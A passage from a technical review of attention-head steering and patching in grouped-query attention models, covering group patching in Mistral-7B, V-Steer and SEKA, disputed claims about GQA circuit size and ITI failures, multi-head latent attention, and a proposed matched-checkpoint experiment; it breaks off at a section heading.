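Edits to cached keys or values must be made per KV group. Go and Park face the same constraint when they compress the cache. They decide what to keep group by group, because deleting an entry frees memory only if every query head in the group can do without it.

Each query head has its own queries, attention weights and output, so an intervention on these can target a single head or the whole group. Treating the group as a unit can still help. Heads that share keys and values have the same information available, so they may well have similar functions. Editing only one of them could then have little effect because the others are unchanged.

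### Group patching in Mistral-7B

*A Implies B* (2024) describes a likely case in Mistral-7B, which has 32 query heads and eight KV heads per layer. The model receives two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and some facts, such as that A and D are true and B is false. It must then work out whether C is true, starting its answer with the fact that settles the question. The experimenters changed the question from C to E, which changed the correct first word from A to D, and patched head outputs from one run into the other. A score of 1 means the patch changed the model's preference as much as changing the question did, and 0 means it had no effect.

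Patching heads one at a time gave high scores to a small set of heads, but heads 25 and 26 in layer 9 (counting from 0) had only somewhat positive scores. The experimenters then patched all four heads of each KV group together, and patching heads 24 to 27 in layer 9 also had a large effect. They suggest that when a patch changes only one head, the others in its group can overwhelm it and preserve the original answer. Group patching did not show which heads in the group mattered. After examining the attention patterns, the experimenters added heads 25 and 26 to the circuit, the set of heads that carries out the task, because both attend mostly to the rule in question.

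Patching all four heads would also give a higher score than patching any one if each head contributed a little and the contributions simply added up, without any compensation. Comparing the group's effect with the sum of the four single-head effects would help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to find the heads.

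A separate experiment supports including the group. The experimenters swapped the order of the two rules, which changes the position of the relevant rule but not the answer. They then patched the keys of the rule tokens, one KV head at a time, so that a head that would attend to the right rule would attend to the wrong one instead. Heads 24 to 27 of layer 9 read one of the three KV heads whose patched keys raised the model's loss most.

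Patching keys also revealed heads 20 to 23 of layer 15, which the earlier patching had missed. They look up the rule too, but less accurately. Grouping by KV head won't catch every duplicate, since heads in different layers can perform the same function.

The final circuit has 14 heads. When the experimenters replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's output for the other question, the model kept 98% of its normal preference for the correct answer. Leaving the five rule-locating heads out of the circuit reversed the preference. The experimenters left out all five together, so the test does not show how much the two in layer 9 contribute.

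### Five ways to score a group

Suppose that editing each head of a group on its own would change the target behaviour by 0.8, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 logits, and that a method flags any head above 0.5. Suppose also that the third and fourth heads act through the same later component, so that editing both lowers the target behaviour by 0.5 logits instead of the 0.8 expected from adding their separate effects. The usual rules then give different results for the group.

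| Rule | Group score | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any head flagged | Yes if any head is above 0.5 | Yes | Edit |
| Maximum | Highest head score | 0.8 | Edit, with high priority |
| Mean | Average head score | −0.025 | Leave alone |
| Sum of effects | Total of the head scores | −0.1 | Leave alone |
| Direct measurement | Effect of editing the whole group | 0.2 | Edit, with low priority |

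Conversely, the any-head rule rejects a group with four scores of 0.3, and the maximum ranks it far below the first group, although its effects add up to 1.2. Something like this may have happened in layer 9 of Mistral.

The any-head rule is a yes-or-no version of the maximum. The mean and the sum rank groups in the same order, because every group in a model normally has the same number of heads.

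Most published reasons for preferring one rule over another come from cache compression, where the scores belong to cached tokens. *KVpop* (2026), on cache pruning, takes the maximum by default, which keeps a token if any query head relies on it strongly. It recommends the mean when usefulness to the whole group matters more, but warns that the mean can underrate a token that is crucial to one head. *QUOKA* (2026), which selects cached entries while the model reads a long prompt, uses the mean because the importance of different heads is correlated. Go and Park add up the scores of a group's heads.

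*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) compared three ways of combining scores across queries and found none consistently best. It tried the mean, the maximum and the root mean square, which lies between the other two. The comparison did not cover combining scores across the heads of a group.

These preferences don't automatically carry over to steering. Compression keeps what a rule selects, so selecting too much only uses extra memory, while selecting too little can delete something a head needs. Steering changes the groups it selects, so a rule that selects too much will disturb heads that should have been left alone.

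For causal scores, the sum has a better justification. If g_i is the gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to the output of head i, and δ_i is the planned change to that output, attribution patching estimates the effect of changing the whole group as

Σ_{i in group} g_i · δ_i,

which is the sum of the single-head estimates. It is important to keep the signs. Adding absolute values would give the example group a score of 1.7 and rank it very highly. For an edit to cached values, no separate sum is necessary, because the gradient with respect to a shared value already adds up the effects through all r heads. Like any first-order estimate, this one ignores interactions such as the one between the third and fourth heads.

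Measuring a group's effect directly includes interactions within the group. In *Periodic Weak Spots*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) knock out one KV head at a time by replacing the outputs of all the query heads that read it with their averages over other prompts. They do this only at the final position and leave the rest of the computation unchanged. They found that in models that compress the cache in fixed windows of tokens, some KV heads mattered mainly for information at particular positions within a window. Averaging over all positions could make such a head look unimportant, so the choice of test prompts still matters.

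Patching groups also takes less compute than patching heads. With 50 prompt pairs, patching every group in Llama-3.1-8B takes 12,800 passes, compared with 51,200 for every head. Anyone who has the compute to patch single heads and plans to edit keys or values should probably patch groups instead. Ideally, the test would use the planned edit itself, since replacing head outputs and changing cached values can have different effects.

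### How far the any-head rule widens an edit

If a method flags a share p of query heads independently, a group of r heads contains no flagged head with probability (1 − p)^r, so the any-head rule selects 1 − (1 − p)^r of the groups. With 10% of heads flagged, it selects 34% of groups in Llama-3.1-8B, 52% in Qwen2.5-7B and 57% in Llama-3.1-70B. In Llama-3.1-405B, where 16 query heads share each KV head, it would select 81%, so an edit meant for a tenth of the heads would affect most of them.

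These figures are lower when flagged heads cluster in the same groups, because one edit to a group covers all the flagged heads in it. If the selected groups contain m flagged heads on average, the rule selects rp/m of all groups.

| Group size r | Heads flagged independently | Two flagged heads per selected group | Every head flagged in each selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 20% | 10% |
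| 7 | 52% | 35% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 40% | 10% |

The 14 heads in the Mistral circuit are clustered, reading only ten KV heads because four pairs each share one. Placing the heads at random within their layers would give about 0.7 such pairs on average. The pair in layer 9 is weak evidence of clustering because the experimenters found it by patching groups. Without it, three pairs remain, compared with an expected 0.6.

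Other measurements show almost no overlap beyond chance between query heads in the same group. In *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026), a method that skips unimportant key dimensions needed 67.5% of all key dimensions for one query head of the language model BitNet, and 97.9% for a group of four. The group would have needed 98.9% if each head's dimensions had been chosen independently. These figures concern key dimensions, not flagged heads, but they suggest that query heads can use the same keys in quite different ways.

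### V-Steer: scaling cached values

Zeng and colleagues apply the any-head rule in V-Steer, their method for making a model follow the system prompt when a user request conflicts with it. For example, the system prompt might specify English while the user asks for French. Span A is the tokens of the system's instruction, and span B is the tokens of the user's instruction.

1. V-Steer runs the model on the prompt once, stores the cache and notes the most likely next token, y.
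2. It measures how much each prompt token contributes to the score of y through each head. This is called direct logit attribution. For token t and query head i, which reads KV head g, the contribution is c_i(t) = a_i(t) U_y · W_O,i v_g(t), where U_y is the unembedding vector of y. Adding up the contributions over each span gives φ_i(A) and φ_i(B).
3. It flags head i if the user's instruction contributes more than the system's, that is, if φ_i(B) > φ_i(A) + ε, where ε is a small margin.
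4. It selects every KV head that has at least one flagged query head.
5. In the selected KV heads, it multiplies the cached values of span A by 3.5 and those of span B by 0.25.
6. The model generates its answer from the edited cache.

The edit happens only once, so it barely slows generation. Llama-3.1-8B took 10.4 milliseconds per token with the edit, 10.3 without steering, and 24.7 when Zeng and colleagues rescaled attention weights instead.

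Direct logit attribution ignores the final normalisation and anything later layers do with a head's output. V-Steer also computes the attribution only for the first token of the answer, so it could miss heads that matter for an instruction about how the answer should end.

Zeng and colleagues call the any-head rule conservative, because it leaves no query head through which the unwanted instruction can pass unchanged. It is less conservative about side effects. Scaling the shared values changes the direct contribution of the whole group to the score of y by

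Σ_{i in group} (2.5 φ_i(A) − 0.75 φ_i(B)).

If the model is about to obey the user, the edit should lower this score. A flagged head with a positive φ_i(B) helps lower it only if φ_i(A) is below 0.3 φ_i(B), and the other heads in the group may raise it. V-Steer has already computed every term, so one could rank groups by this sum with almost no extra computation. The sum would leave out any rise in the score of the word that the system prompt calls for, because V-Steer does not identify that word.

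The main test was Control Illusion, a benchmark of directly conflicting instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the system prompt, before and after steering. "Simple" and "rich" describe the complexity of the instructions, and "Pure" and "Task" are two ways of presenting the same conflicts.

| Model | Group size r | Simple, Pure | Simple, Task | Rich, Pure | Rich, Task |
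|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 6.8 → 83.5 | 6.6 → 85.6 | 10.8 → 79.8 | 7.3 → 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 10.1 → 74.2 | 9.1 → 73.8 | 8.9 → 75.9 | 8.8 → 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 14.2 → 83.2 | 4.9 → 92.0 | 17.8 → 74.9 | 4.3 → 83.5 |

Telling the model in the system prompt that it must always follow the instruction raised compliance to at most 31.7%. Steering worked about as well in Llama-3.1-70B as in Llama-3.1-8B, which has half as many query heads per key-value group, so larger groups did not obviously make the method less effective.

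V-Steer did less well on IHEval, a broader benchmark that also includes conflicts with tool outputs. It raised the overall score from 11.4% to 38.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.8% to 37.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. When the conflicting instruction was inside a tool's output, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero with and without steering.

Zeng and colleagues tested their selection of heads only in Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the random and all-head edits described earlier, they edited exactly the heads that V-Steer had not selected. Compliance was between 5.4% and 16.2%, close to its level without steering, so the selection had found most of the heads that matter. They also replaced direct logit attribution with a gradient score that includes effects through later layers. Compliance was then between 78.9% and 86.2%, only slightly higher than with V-Steer in three of the four settings.

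None of these comparisons tests the any-head rule against another way of scoring groups, so it is unclear whether a KV head is worth editing when only one of its four query heads is flagged. The random control, which edited half of the heads and reached 58.6% compliance in one setting, probably selected KV heads directly. If it had selected query heads and then applied the any-head rule, it would have edited about 94% of the KV heads, and compliance should have been close to the 83.9% from editing all of them.

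Steering also lowered scores when the system and user instructions agreed. In Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer reduced the average IHEval score by 2.0 points, but two safety scores fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points. A cruder version, which treats the whole system message as span A and the whole user message as span B, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 57.6%. This drop is unsurprising because the user message contains the question. Multiplying the values of span B by 0.75 instead of 0.25 limited the loss to 1.9 points, with 60.6% compliance on Control Illusion.

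### SEKA: scoring the shared keys

SEKA, the method in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, scores the shared keys directly, so it doesn't need a rule for combining head scores. It is meant for prompts in which the user highlights a passage that the model should attend to.

1. A language model writes about 100 synthetic examples, each with two unrelated sentences and a question about each. One sentence might be about a fund manager who invests capital, and the other about a climate model.
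2. SEKA runs the target model on each sentence after its own question, after the unrelated question and with no question. It records the keys of the answer tokens, such as "capital", in all three cases.
3. For each KV head, it computes the average distance between the keys recorded with the relevant question and those recorded with the irrelevant one, D = (1/N) Σ_n ‖k_n⁺ − k_n⁻‖. It selects the KV head if D reaches a threshold, δ_min.
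4. It multiplies the matrix of no-question keys by the matrix of relevant-question keys and finds the main directions of the result by singular value decomposition. The leading directions define a projection, P₊. A similar calculation with the irrelevant-question keys keeps the weakest directions and gives P₋.
5. In the selected KV heads, it replaces the key k of every highlighted token with k + (g₊P₊k + g₋P₋k)/2, where g₊ and g₋ set the strength.

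On one task, the best setting for Qwen3-8B was g₊ = 2.4 and g₋ = 0. With these values, the edit multiplies the part of the key inside the chosen subspace by 2.2 and leaves the rest unchanged.

D shows which keys respond to relevance but not which KV heads affect the answer, a weakness it shares with probes. It also depends on key length, so it may favour KV heads with long keys.

In a GQA model, query heads in the same group can respond differently to the same edited key. With g₋ = 0, the edit changes the attention score by g₊ q · P₊k/(2√d). For positive g₊, this change is positive only if the query and key point the same way within the subspace. One edit can therefore increase attention to the highlighted text in some heads of a group and reduce it in others. This may be why the best g₊ for Gemma-3-12B was negative on one task.

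SEKA worked well in all five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested. Each CounterFact prompt gives an old fact and a highlighted new fact that contradicts it. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the new fact rose from 38–55% to 98–99%. In Bias in Bios, the model has to identify a person's occupation, which is stated in the highlighted first sentence of a biography. Accuracy rose from 76–91% to 89–93%. The third task is to rewrite a biography with "they" in place of "he" and "she". Scores rose in every model, with the largest gain in Gemma-3-4B, from 41.3 to 81.5.

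The evidence for selecting KV heads is more mixed. The only test of selection replaced the learned projections with random ones. The table gives the scores with selected KV heads, then with all KV heads.

| Model | CounterFact | Bias in Bios | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.0 → 86.1 | 86.6 → 71.8 | 90.4 → 42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 → 95.2 | 87.3 → 74.9 | 98.1 → 80.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.3 → 95.3 | 88.0 → 88.4 | 96.3 → 88.6 |
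| Gemma-3-4B | 95.1 → 94.5 | 85.6 → 77.2 | 53.6 → 51.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.1 → 61.0 | 91.8 → 90.5 | 47.3 → 55.6 |

Selection helped in 12 of the 15 cases, sometimes by a lot. On the pronoun task, editing every KV head of Qwen3-4B with random projections reduced the score to far below the unedited model's 93.1. But the comparison doesn't show how learned projections would perform if applied to every KV head, so the paper's conclusion that selection is essential goes too far. For Gemma-3-12B on Bias in Bios, the best threshold on validation data was zero, so SEKA edited all the KV heads.

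The threshold needs tuning for each model and task, and small changes can matter. In one experiment, the answer to a question was in one of 30 passages. Models tend to miss answers in the middle passages, and highlighting those passages can correct this. In Qwen3-8B, raising the threshold from 0.16 to 0.18 reduced the number of edited KV heads from 58 to 31, out of 288. Thresholds of 0.165 and 0.17, which select 48 and 41 KV heads, made accuracy more even across positions without much loss at the beginning or end.

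The same paper also tested SEKA's choice of KV heads with PASTA, an edit that rescales attention weights and doesn't require groups. The experimenters applied PASTA to all the query heads that read SEKA's selected KV heads, instead of using its usual head-by-head search. On the main score for each of the three tasks, the group-based choice did better in seven of the 15 combinations of model and task, and PASTA's search did better in eight. On CounterFact, the search did better in all three Qwen models, by 14 to 27 points, while the group-based choice did better in both Gemma models.

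## Comparing standard and grouped-query attention

Grouping directly affects only edits to keys and values. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of sites for steering queries or head outputs, but Llama-2-7B has four times as many for editing cached values. Each cached-value edit affects one of a layer's 32 query heads in Llama-2-7B and four of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The finer sites take longer to search. Llama-2-7B offers about 65 times as many ways to choose three KV heads as Llama-3.1-8B does. Wide sites can be convenient for suppressing a behaviour completely, because editing a KV head affects every query head that shares it. Someone who needs to leave one of those query heads unchanged will prefer MHA, or will edit head outputs instead.

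Some researchers have also suggested that GQA makes behaviours easier to locate, causes some steering methods to fail, or makes models more fragile. The evidence for all three claims is weak, mainly because the models compared differ in much more than their attention.

### Circuit size in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that GQA models have far more concentrated circuits than MHA models. The study compared three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models with MHA, with three sizes of Qwen2.5. It used three tasks:

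- **Names.** Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a mango, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Performance is the difference between the two names' logits.
- **Induction.** The model should repeat a pair of tokens from earlier in a random sequence.
- **Facts.** The model should complete statements such as "The capital of France is". The full set has 493 facts, each with a one-token answer.

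Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until a model had lost 80% of its performance. This took 1 to 6 ablations in Qwen2.5 and 2 to 135 in Pythia. In the two models closest in size, it took 22 ablations for induction and 50 for facts in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 6 and 1 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts circuit size better than parameter count does, and that large GQA models may be easier to interpret than most researchers assume.

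The paper gives inconsistent numbers of ablations for fact recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. One passage gives eight, but the results table and another passage give one. This affects Venkatesh's claim that fact recall collapses to a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If one ablation is already enough at 0.5 billion, the bottleneck moves to a different layer in the larger models, but the circuit doesn't get smaller by this measure.

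### The same results in query heads

Ablating one KV head in Qwen2.5 removes much more of a layer's attention than ablating one head in Pythia. Pythia-1.4B has 16 heads per layer, so ablating one removes a sixteenth of the layer's attention. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two KV heads per layer, so ablating one KV head removes the six query heads that share it, or half of the layer's attention. Venkatesh treats this sharing as the reason GQA circuits are concentrated, but it also means that the study compared edits of different sizes.

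The published rankings suggest that every ablation in Qwen2.5 affected a whole KV group. On the name task, the five top-ranked heads were heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in the 0.5B model, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0 in the 1.5B model, and heads 1 to 5 of layer 0 in the 7B model. In each model, all five share a KV head. They appear in numerical order, as they would if their scores were tied. If the scores were distinct and the order were random, the five heads would be in ascending order in all three models about once in 1.7 million times.

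The table therefore converts ablations into query heads. For Qwen2.5, the number before the arrow is the published number of ablations, and the number after it is the number of query heads they silenced. The induction figures are ranges because several of the ablated heads may have used the same KV head. "Known facts" are those a given model answers correctly, and "shared facts" are those every model in the family answers correctly.

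| Model | Query heads in all | Names | Induction | Known facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 → 7 | 2 → 7–14 | 1 → 7 | 1 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 → 6 | 6 → 6–36 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 → 7 | 6 → 7–42 | 1 → 7 | 1 → 7 |

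On the name task, the advantage of GQA disappears. Pythia's performance fell by 80% after two to five query heads were removed, and Qwen2.5's fell by the same amount after six or seven. The Qwen2.5 figures are upper limits, since a single query head in the group may have caused the entire drop.

Effect sizes show a similar pattern. The most damaging ablation lowered the preference for the right name by 0.11, 0.23 and 0.25 logits in the three Pythia models, and by 0.77, 1.86 and 0.95 in the three Qwen2.5 models. Per query head silenced, the Qwen2.5 figures are 0.11, 0.31 and 0.14. However, the Pythia models were poor at this task, so their low counts are less impressive. Pythia-1.4B preferred the right name by only 0.41 logits, or odds of about 60 to 40, so a small loss was enough to reach the 80% mark.

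For induction, the ranges are too wide to say which family is more concentrated. For facts, the difference between the families is smaller but remains. On the shared facts, 13% of heads had to be ablated in Pythia-1.4B and at most 1.8% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a sevenfold difference instead of a fiftyfold one. On known facts, only four heads had to be ablated in Pythia-6.9B, fewer than the seven that a single ablation disables in Qwen2.5-7B.

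The fact comparison is also the least controlled of the three. Pythia completed plain sentences, while Qwen2.5 received prompts in a question-and-answer format. The shared set contained 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of the architecture.

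### A bottleneck or general damage

Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 7B model each had one KV head in layer 0 that was the most important for both names and facts. Every later layer receives what layer 0 adds to the residual stream, so a head there that two such different tasks depend on may not belong to a circuit for either. It could resemble the "universal head" that Bair and colleagues found near the start of Llama-3.1-8B.

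As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that ablation isn't always harmful, but not that the damage from the layer 0 ablation is specific to the task. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text after the layer 0 ablation would test that. General damage would also explain why the top head in Qwen2.5 was the same for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh presents as a sign that GQA circuits are stable enough to monitor.

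It is also unclear whether the 97.2% loss of fact recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B came from ablating one KV head in layer 0, as stated in the text, or all the heads in that layer, as stated in the table caption. Ablating all the heads in a layer can be just as damaging in an MHA model. In Pythia-6.9B, doing so in layer 16 eliminated recall of known facts.

Other work suggests that MHA models differ a lot. In Xu's experiments, ablating eight heads nearly eliminated induction in Pythia-410M. Xu also reports that circuits for particular abilities contain between 3 and 11 heads across an eightfold range of model sizes. Pythia-1.4B has the same number of heads as Pythia-410M, yet 22 ablations did less damage in Venkatesh's experiments. The two studies used different measures, but the ranking used to choose which heads to remove first probably matters as well.

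*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for two other MHA models. In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% and 3.6% of the benefit each model gets from repeated text. The highest figure for any model in that study was 63.7%. With this much variation, results from one model family can't represent all MHA models.

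Some evidence suggests that training with GQA changes the weights. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) counts the singular values in each projection matrix that are too large to be random, which indicate strong learned directions. The value projections of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen had 6 to 27 times fewer of these large values than the value projections of Llama 1 and 2. Part of the drop comes from matrix size, because sharing reduces the value matrix of an 8B Llama model from 4,096 rows to 1,024. The rest suggests that a shared value projection spreads what it has learned over many directions. A circuit could still use few KV heads, but these results give no reason to expect a few dominant directions inside them.

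Two changes would make Venkatesh's experiment much more informative without any new training. Ablating the head outputs of Qwen2.5 separately would show how many query heads in the critical group matter. Ablating heads in Pythia-1.4B in blocks of eight would silence half a layer at a time, as the group ablations do in Qwen2.5.

### Whether GQA makes Inference-Time Intervention fail

Zhan and colleagues found that ITI failed on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, and suggest that GQA is the likely cause. The table gives their MC1 scores on TruthfulQA for seven models, in order of unsteered accuracy. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

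| Model | Attention | Unsteered | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | MHA | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | MHA | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MHA | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | MHA | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GQA, r = 4 | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GQA, r = 7 | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GQA, r = 7 | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

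ITI lowered accuracy in all three GQA models and raised it in three of the four MHA models, which fits the suggestion, but unsteered accuracy separates the results better. ITI helped every model that started below 30% and hurt every model that started above 35%, including Llama-2-13B-chat, which uses MHA. The GQA models are newer and were more truthful before steering, so a crude edit may simply have less room to improve them and more room to harm them.

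The results also depend on the metric. On MC2, which measures how much of the total probability goes to true answers, ITI raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 57.1 to 58.6 and slightly lowered Llama-2-13B-chat's, from 53.3 to 52.7. The large failures are confined to Qwen2.5. They also appear in free-form answers, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain them. A judge model rated 57.5% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's free-form answers as truthful with ITI, compared with 76.1% without steering and 80.6% with REAL.

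REAL provides the best evidence against blaming the architecture. It makes the same kind of edit as ITI but chooses the heads differently, and it improved all seven models. Sharing keys and values therefore doesn't prevent this edit from working. The problem in Qwen2.5 must be which heads ITI chose or how strongly it edited them.

Steering too strongly can cause the same kind of failure in an MHA model. Zhan and colleagues steered ITI's 48 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat at several strengths. MC1 was 28.5% without steering, 35.2% at a strength of 10, 26.1% at 20 and 21.9% at 30. REAL's heads could be steered more strongly, and their highest MC1 was 42.8%, at a strength of 20. A strength that works for one model's heads may therefore be far too high for another's.

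GQA could still affect the choice of heads. If shared values make probe scores within a KV group more alike, ITI's 48 heads may come from only a few groups. An easy check would be to count the distinct KV heads used by the 48 heads each method chooses. The explanation could also be a coding error, since code written for MHA models can divide activations among the wrong number of heads when the query and KV counts differ.

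Tallini and colleagues' ITI results on other behaviours show no consistent difference between MHA and GQA models either. ITI reduced toxicity in Mistral-7B, which uses GQA, but increased it in DeepSeek-7B, which uses MHA, and in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses GQA. It worked best in Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews and in DeepSeek-7B on sycophancy.

The two increases in toxicity may also reflect how Tallini and colleagues set the steering strength. They followed the original ITI paper and chose the best value from 5 to 30, so they had to apply some steering even if every available strength did harm. Genadi and colleagues succeeded with head edits in Llama 3.2 3B, which also uses GQA, and this is further evidence against blaming the architecture. Overall, the evidence suggests that ITI does not generally fail under GQA, though Qwen2.5 may well be a difficult case.

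### Sensitivity to attention noise

*Alignment Robustness Depends More on Training than Architecture* (2026), a preprint covering more than 25 models, reports that GQA is about 5,800 times as sensitive to random attention noise as MHA at matched scale. If that carried over to steering, it would be a strong reason to use smaller edits in GQA models.

Sharing alone can't directly produce an effect of that size. Suppose the same noise n enters r query heads through their shared values, and head i contributes W_O,i n to the residual stream. For any r vectors, the squared length of the sum is at most r times the sum of the squared lengths. Shared noise can therefore add at most r times as much noise power as independent noise of the same size in each head. In most of the models discussed so far, r is between 4 and 8. Later layers could amplify the difference, but a factor of 5,800 would need some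 other explanation.

The 5,800 figure is a ratio of two averages, so it may be so large simply because the smaller average is close to zero. It also comes from only three random seeds. If the permutation test compared three GQA results with three MHA results, there would be only 20 ways to divide them, and the p-value could not fall below 0.05. The reported p < 0.05 must therefore depend on more detailed data, such as results for individual prompts, which may not be independent.

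*How alignment affects attention specialization across model families*, a forum post about the same results, describes them as "empirical patterns, not causal claims". It also reports that GQA models were more resilient than MHA models in a different test that applied repeated alignment pressure.

The preprint ranks training method above architecture. Preference training reduced a measure of differences between heads by 56.3% in Llama-3.1 but raised it by 4.2% in Mistral, though both use GQA. The noise result is a reason to test several intervention strengths on a GQA model, which is good practice anyway.

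### Sites under multi-head latent attention

Some recent models go further than GQA and make all the heads of a layer share one compressed cache. This is called multi-head latent attention (MLA), and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 use it. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, set out how it works:

1. The layer compresses the residual vector x_t into a short latent vector c(t), typically of 512 numbers, and normalises it.
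2. Each head computes its own keys and values from this latent vector with its own matrices: k_i(t) = W_UK,i c(t) and v_i(t) = W_UV,i c(t). RoPE does not rotate these keys.
3. A separate rotated key, p(t), carries information about position. It has 64 entries, and every head uses the same one.
4. The attention score adds the two parts together, so it is proportional to q_i · k_i(t) + q_i′ · p(t), where q_i′ is a second, rotated query belonging to head i.

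The cache holds only c(t) and p(t), a total of 576 numbers per token in each layer. An MHA layer with 64 heads of width 128 would store 16,384, and a GQA layer with eight KV heads of the same width would store 2,048.

Each head still has its own queries and output, which remain separate intervention sites. All heads in a layer share the cached latent vector c(t), so the smallest site in the cache is in effect the whole layer. In Kimi-K2, editing c(t) affects the keys and values of all 64 heads.

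Adding the same vector δ to every cached latent vector turns out to be simple. Its effect on the keys cancels in the softmax, because RoPE does not rotate this part of them. Only the values change, and the layer's attention output shifts by

(Σ_i W_O,i W_UV,i) δ.

This is another constant layer bias, limited to a subspace of at most 512 dimensions. By contrast, editing the latent vectors of selected tokens changes both where every head attends and the values it reads there, so the key and value edits inevitably interact.

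Editing one head's values is awkward because fast implementations never compute them. Instead, they multiply the query by W_UK,i, average the latent vectors, and then apply W_UV,i to the average. Adding a fixed vector to the head's output is easier and has exactly the same effect as adding it to the head's values.

Little research so far has examined which sites matter in MLA models. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) analysed a model with 114 million parameters and a 128-dimensional latent vector, and found an average effective rank of only 59. If larger models also leave much of the latent space unused, random control vectors would fall partly in directions that hardly matter, making a chosen steering vector look better than it is. The paper also reports that induction heads are concentrated in a single layer, but it covers one training run and has no matched MHA model, so it doesn't show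 whether the shared latent vector causes this.

### A matched-checkpoint test

To isolate the effect of grouping, an experimenter could convert one MHA model to GQA and compare the two versions:

1. **Convert the model.** Take an MHA model such as Llama-2-7B, average its key and value matrices within groups of four heads, and continue training. Ainslie and colleagues found that averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting from random ones. The query matrices and output projection carry over, so head 10 in the converted model still corresponds to head 10 in the original.
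2. **Train a control.** Give the unconverted model the same extra training on the same data. Otherwise, any difference could come from the training instead of the grouping. At 5% of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens, this means about 100 billion tokens for each version.
3. **Vary the grouping.** Repeat the conversion with different heads grouped together.
4. **Rank and ablate.** Score the query heads of both versions with the same method and prompts. Then count how many query heads each version must lose before its performance falls by 80%.
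5. **Steer both versions.** Compute new steering vectors for each version and make edits of equal size.

The grouping needs to vary because it affects the quality of the converted model. In *Optimised Grouped-Query Attention Mechanism for Transformers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) grouped the heads of Llama-2-7B by their activations, and the resulting model scored 7.5% higher on MMLU than one that grouped neighbouring heads. Their groups can differ in size, which would complicate this test, so an experimenter should probably use the activations only to choose among groupings of equal size.

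In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2024) make heads more alike before merging them. This alignment step doesn't change the original model's output. They removed up to 87.5% of the KV heads in Llama-2-7B with a loss they consider acceptable. Alignment would help keep the standard and grouped-query versions similar in ability, but it changes the coordinates of a head's activations, which is one reason to compute new steering vectors after the conversion.

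Equal values of α would not give edits of equal size. The average of four unrelated value vectors of the same length is half as long as each of them, so a difference-of-means vector in the converted model may start out shorter. A better comparison would match the length of the change each edit makes to the residual stream.

For value edits, the most informative comparison is between one KV head in the converted model and the four corresponding KV heads in the control. Adding the same vector to all four changes the layer's attention output by the same formula as adding it to the shared KV head, so any remaining difference in behaviour would come from what the two versions had learned, not from how many heads the edit reached. Editing only one of the four would show separately how much a more targeted edit helps.

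If Venkatesh is right, the converted model should need fewer query heads removed than the control. If Zhan and colleagues are right about ITI, it should work in the control and fail in the converted model, even with the strength tuned separately for each. The comparison would need several training seeds, because redundant heads can swap ranks by chance.

A negative result would be inconclusive because brief retraining may leave most of the original circuits in place. Models trained from scratch would help, and Liu and colleagues have released a suitable set. They trained 2.9-billion-parameter models on the same 98.3 billion tokens with MHA, GQA, MLA and several other kinds of attention, adjusting MLP width to keep parameter counts equal. The models are similar in quality, with an average perplexity of 13.86 for MHA, 14.14 for GQA and 13.73 for MLA.

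These models have had no instruction tuning, so they suit tests of names, induction and facts better than tests of refusal or sycophancy. Running Venkatesh's three tasks on the MHA and GQA versions, ablating individual head outputs in both, would remove the differences in data, tokeniser and prompt format. It would also take a small fraction of the compute needed for a new conversion.

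## Choosing the layers, the number of sites and the strength

A ranking of candidate sites doesn't determine how many to edit, how to spread the edits across layers or how strong to make them. These choices affect one another. Editing ten heads strongly can change the residual stream as much as editing a hundred weakly, and a vector that is a large edit in an early layer can be a small one in a late layer.

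### Three ways to spread sites across layers

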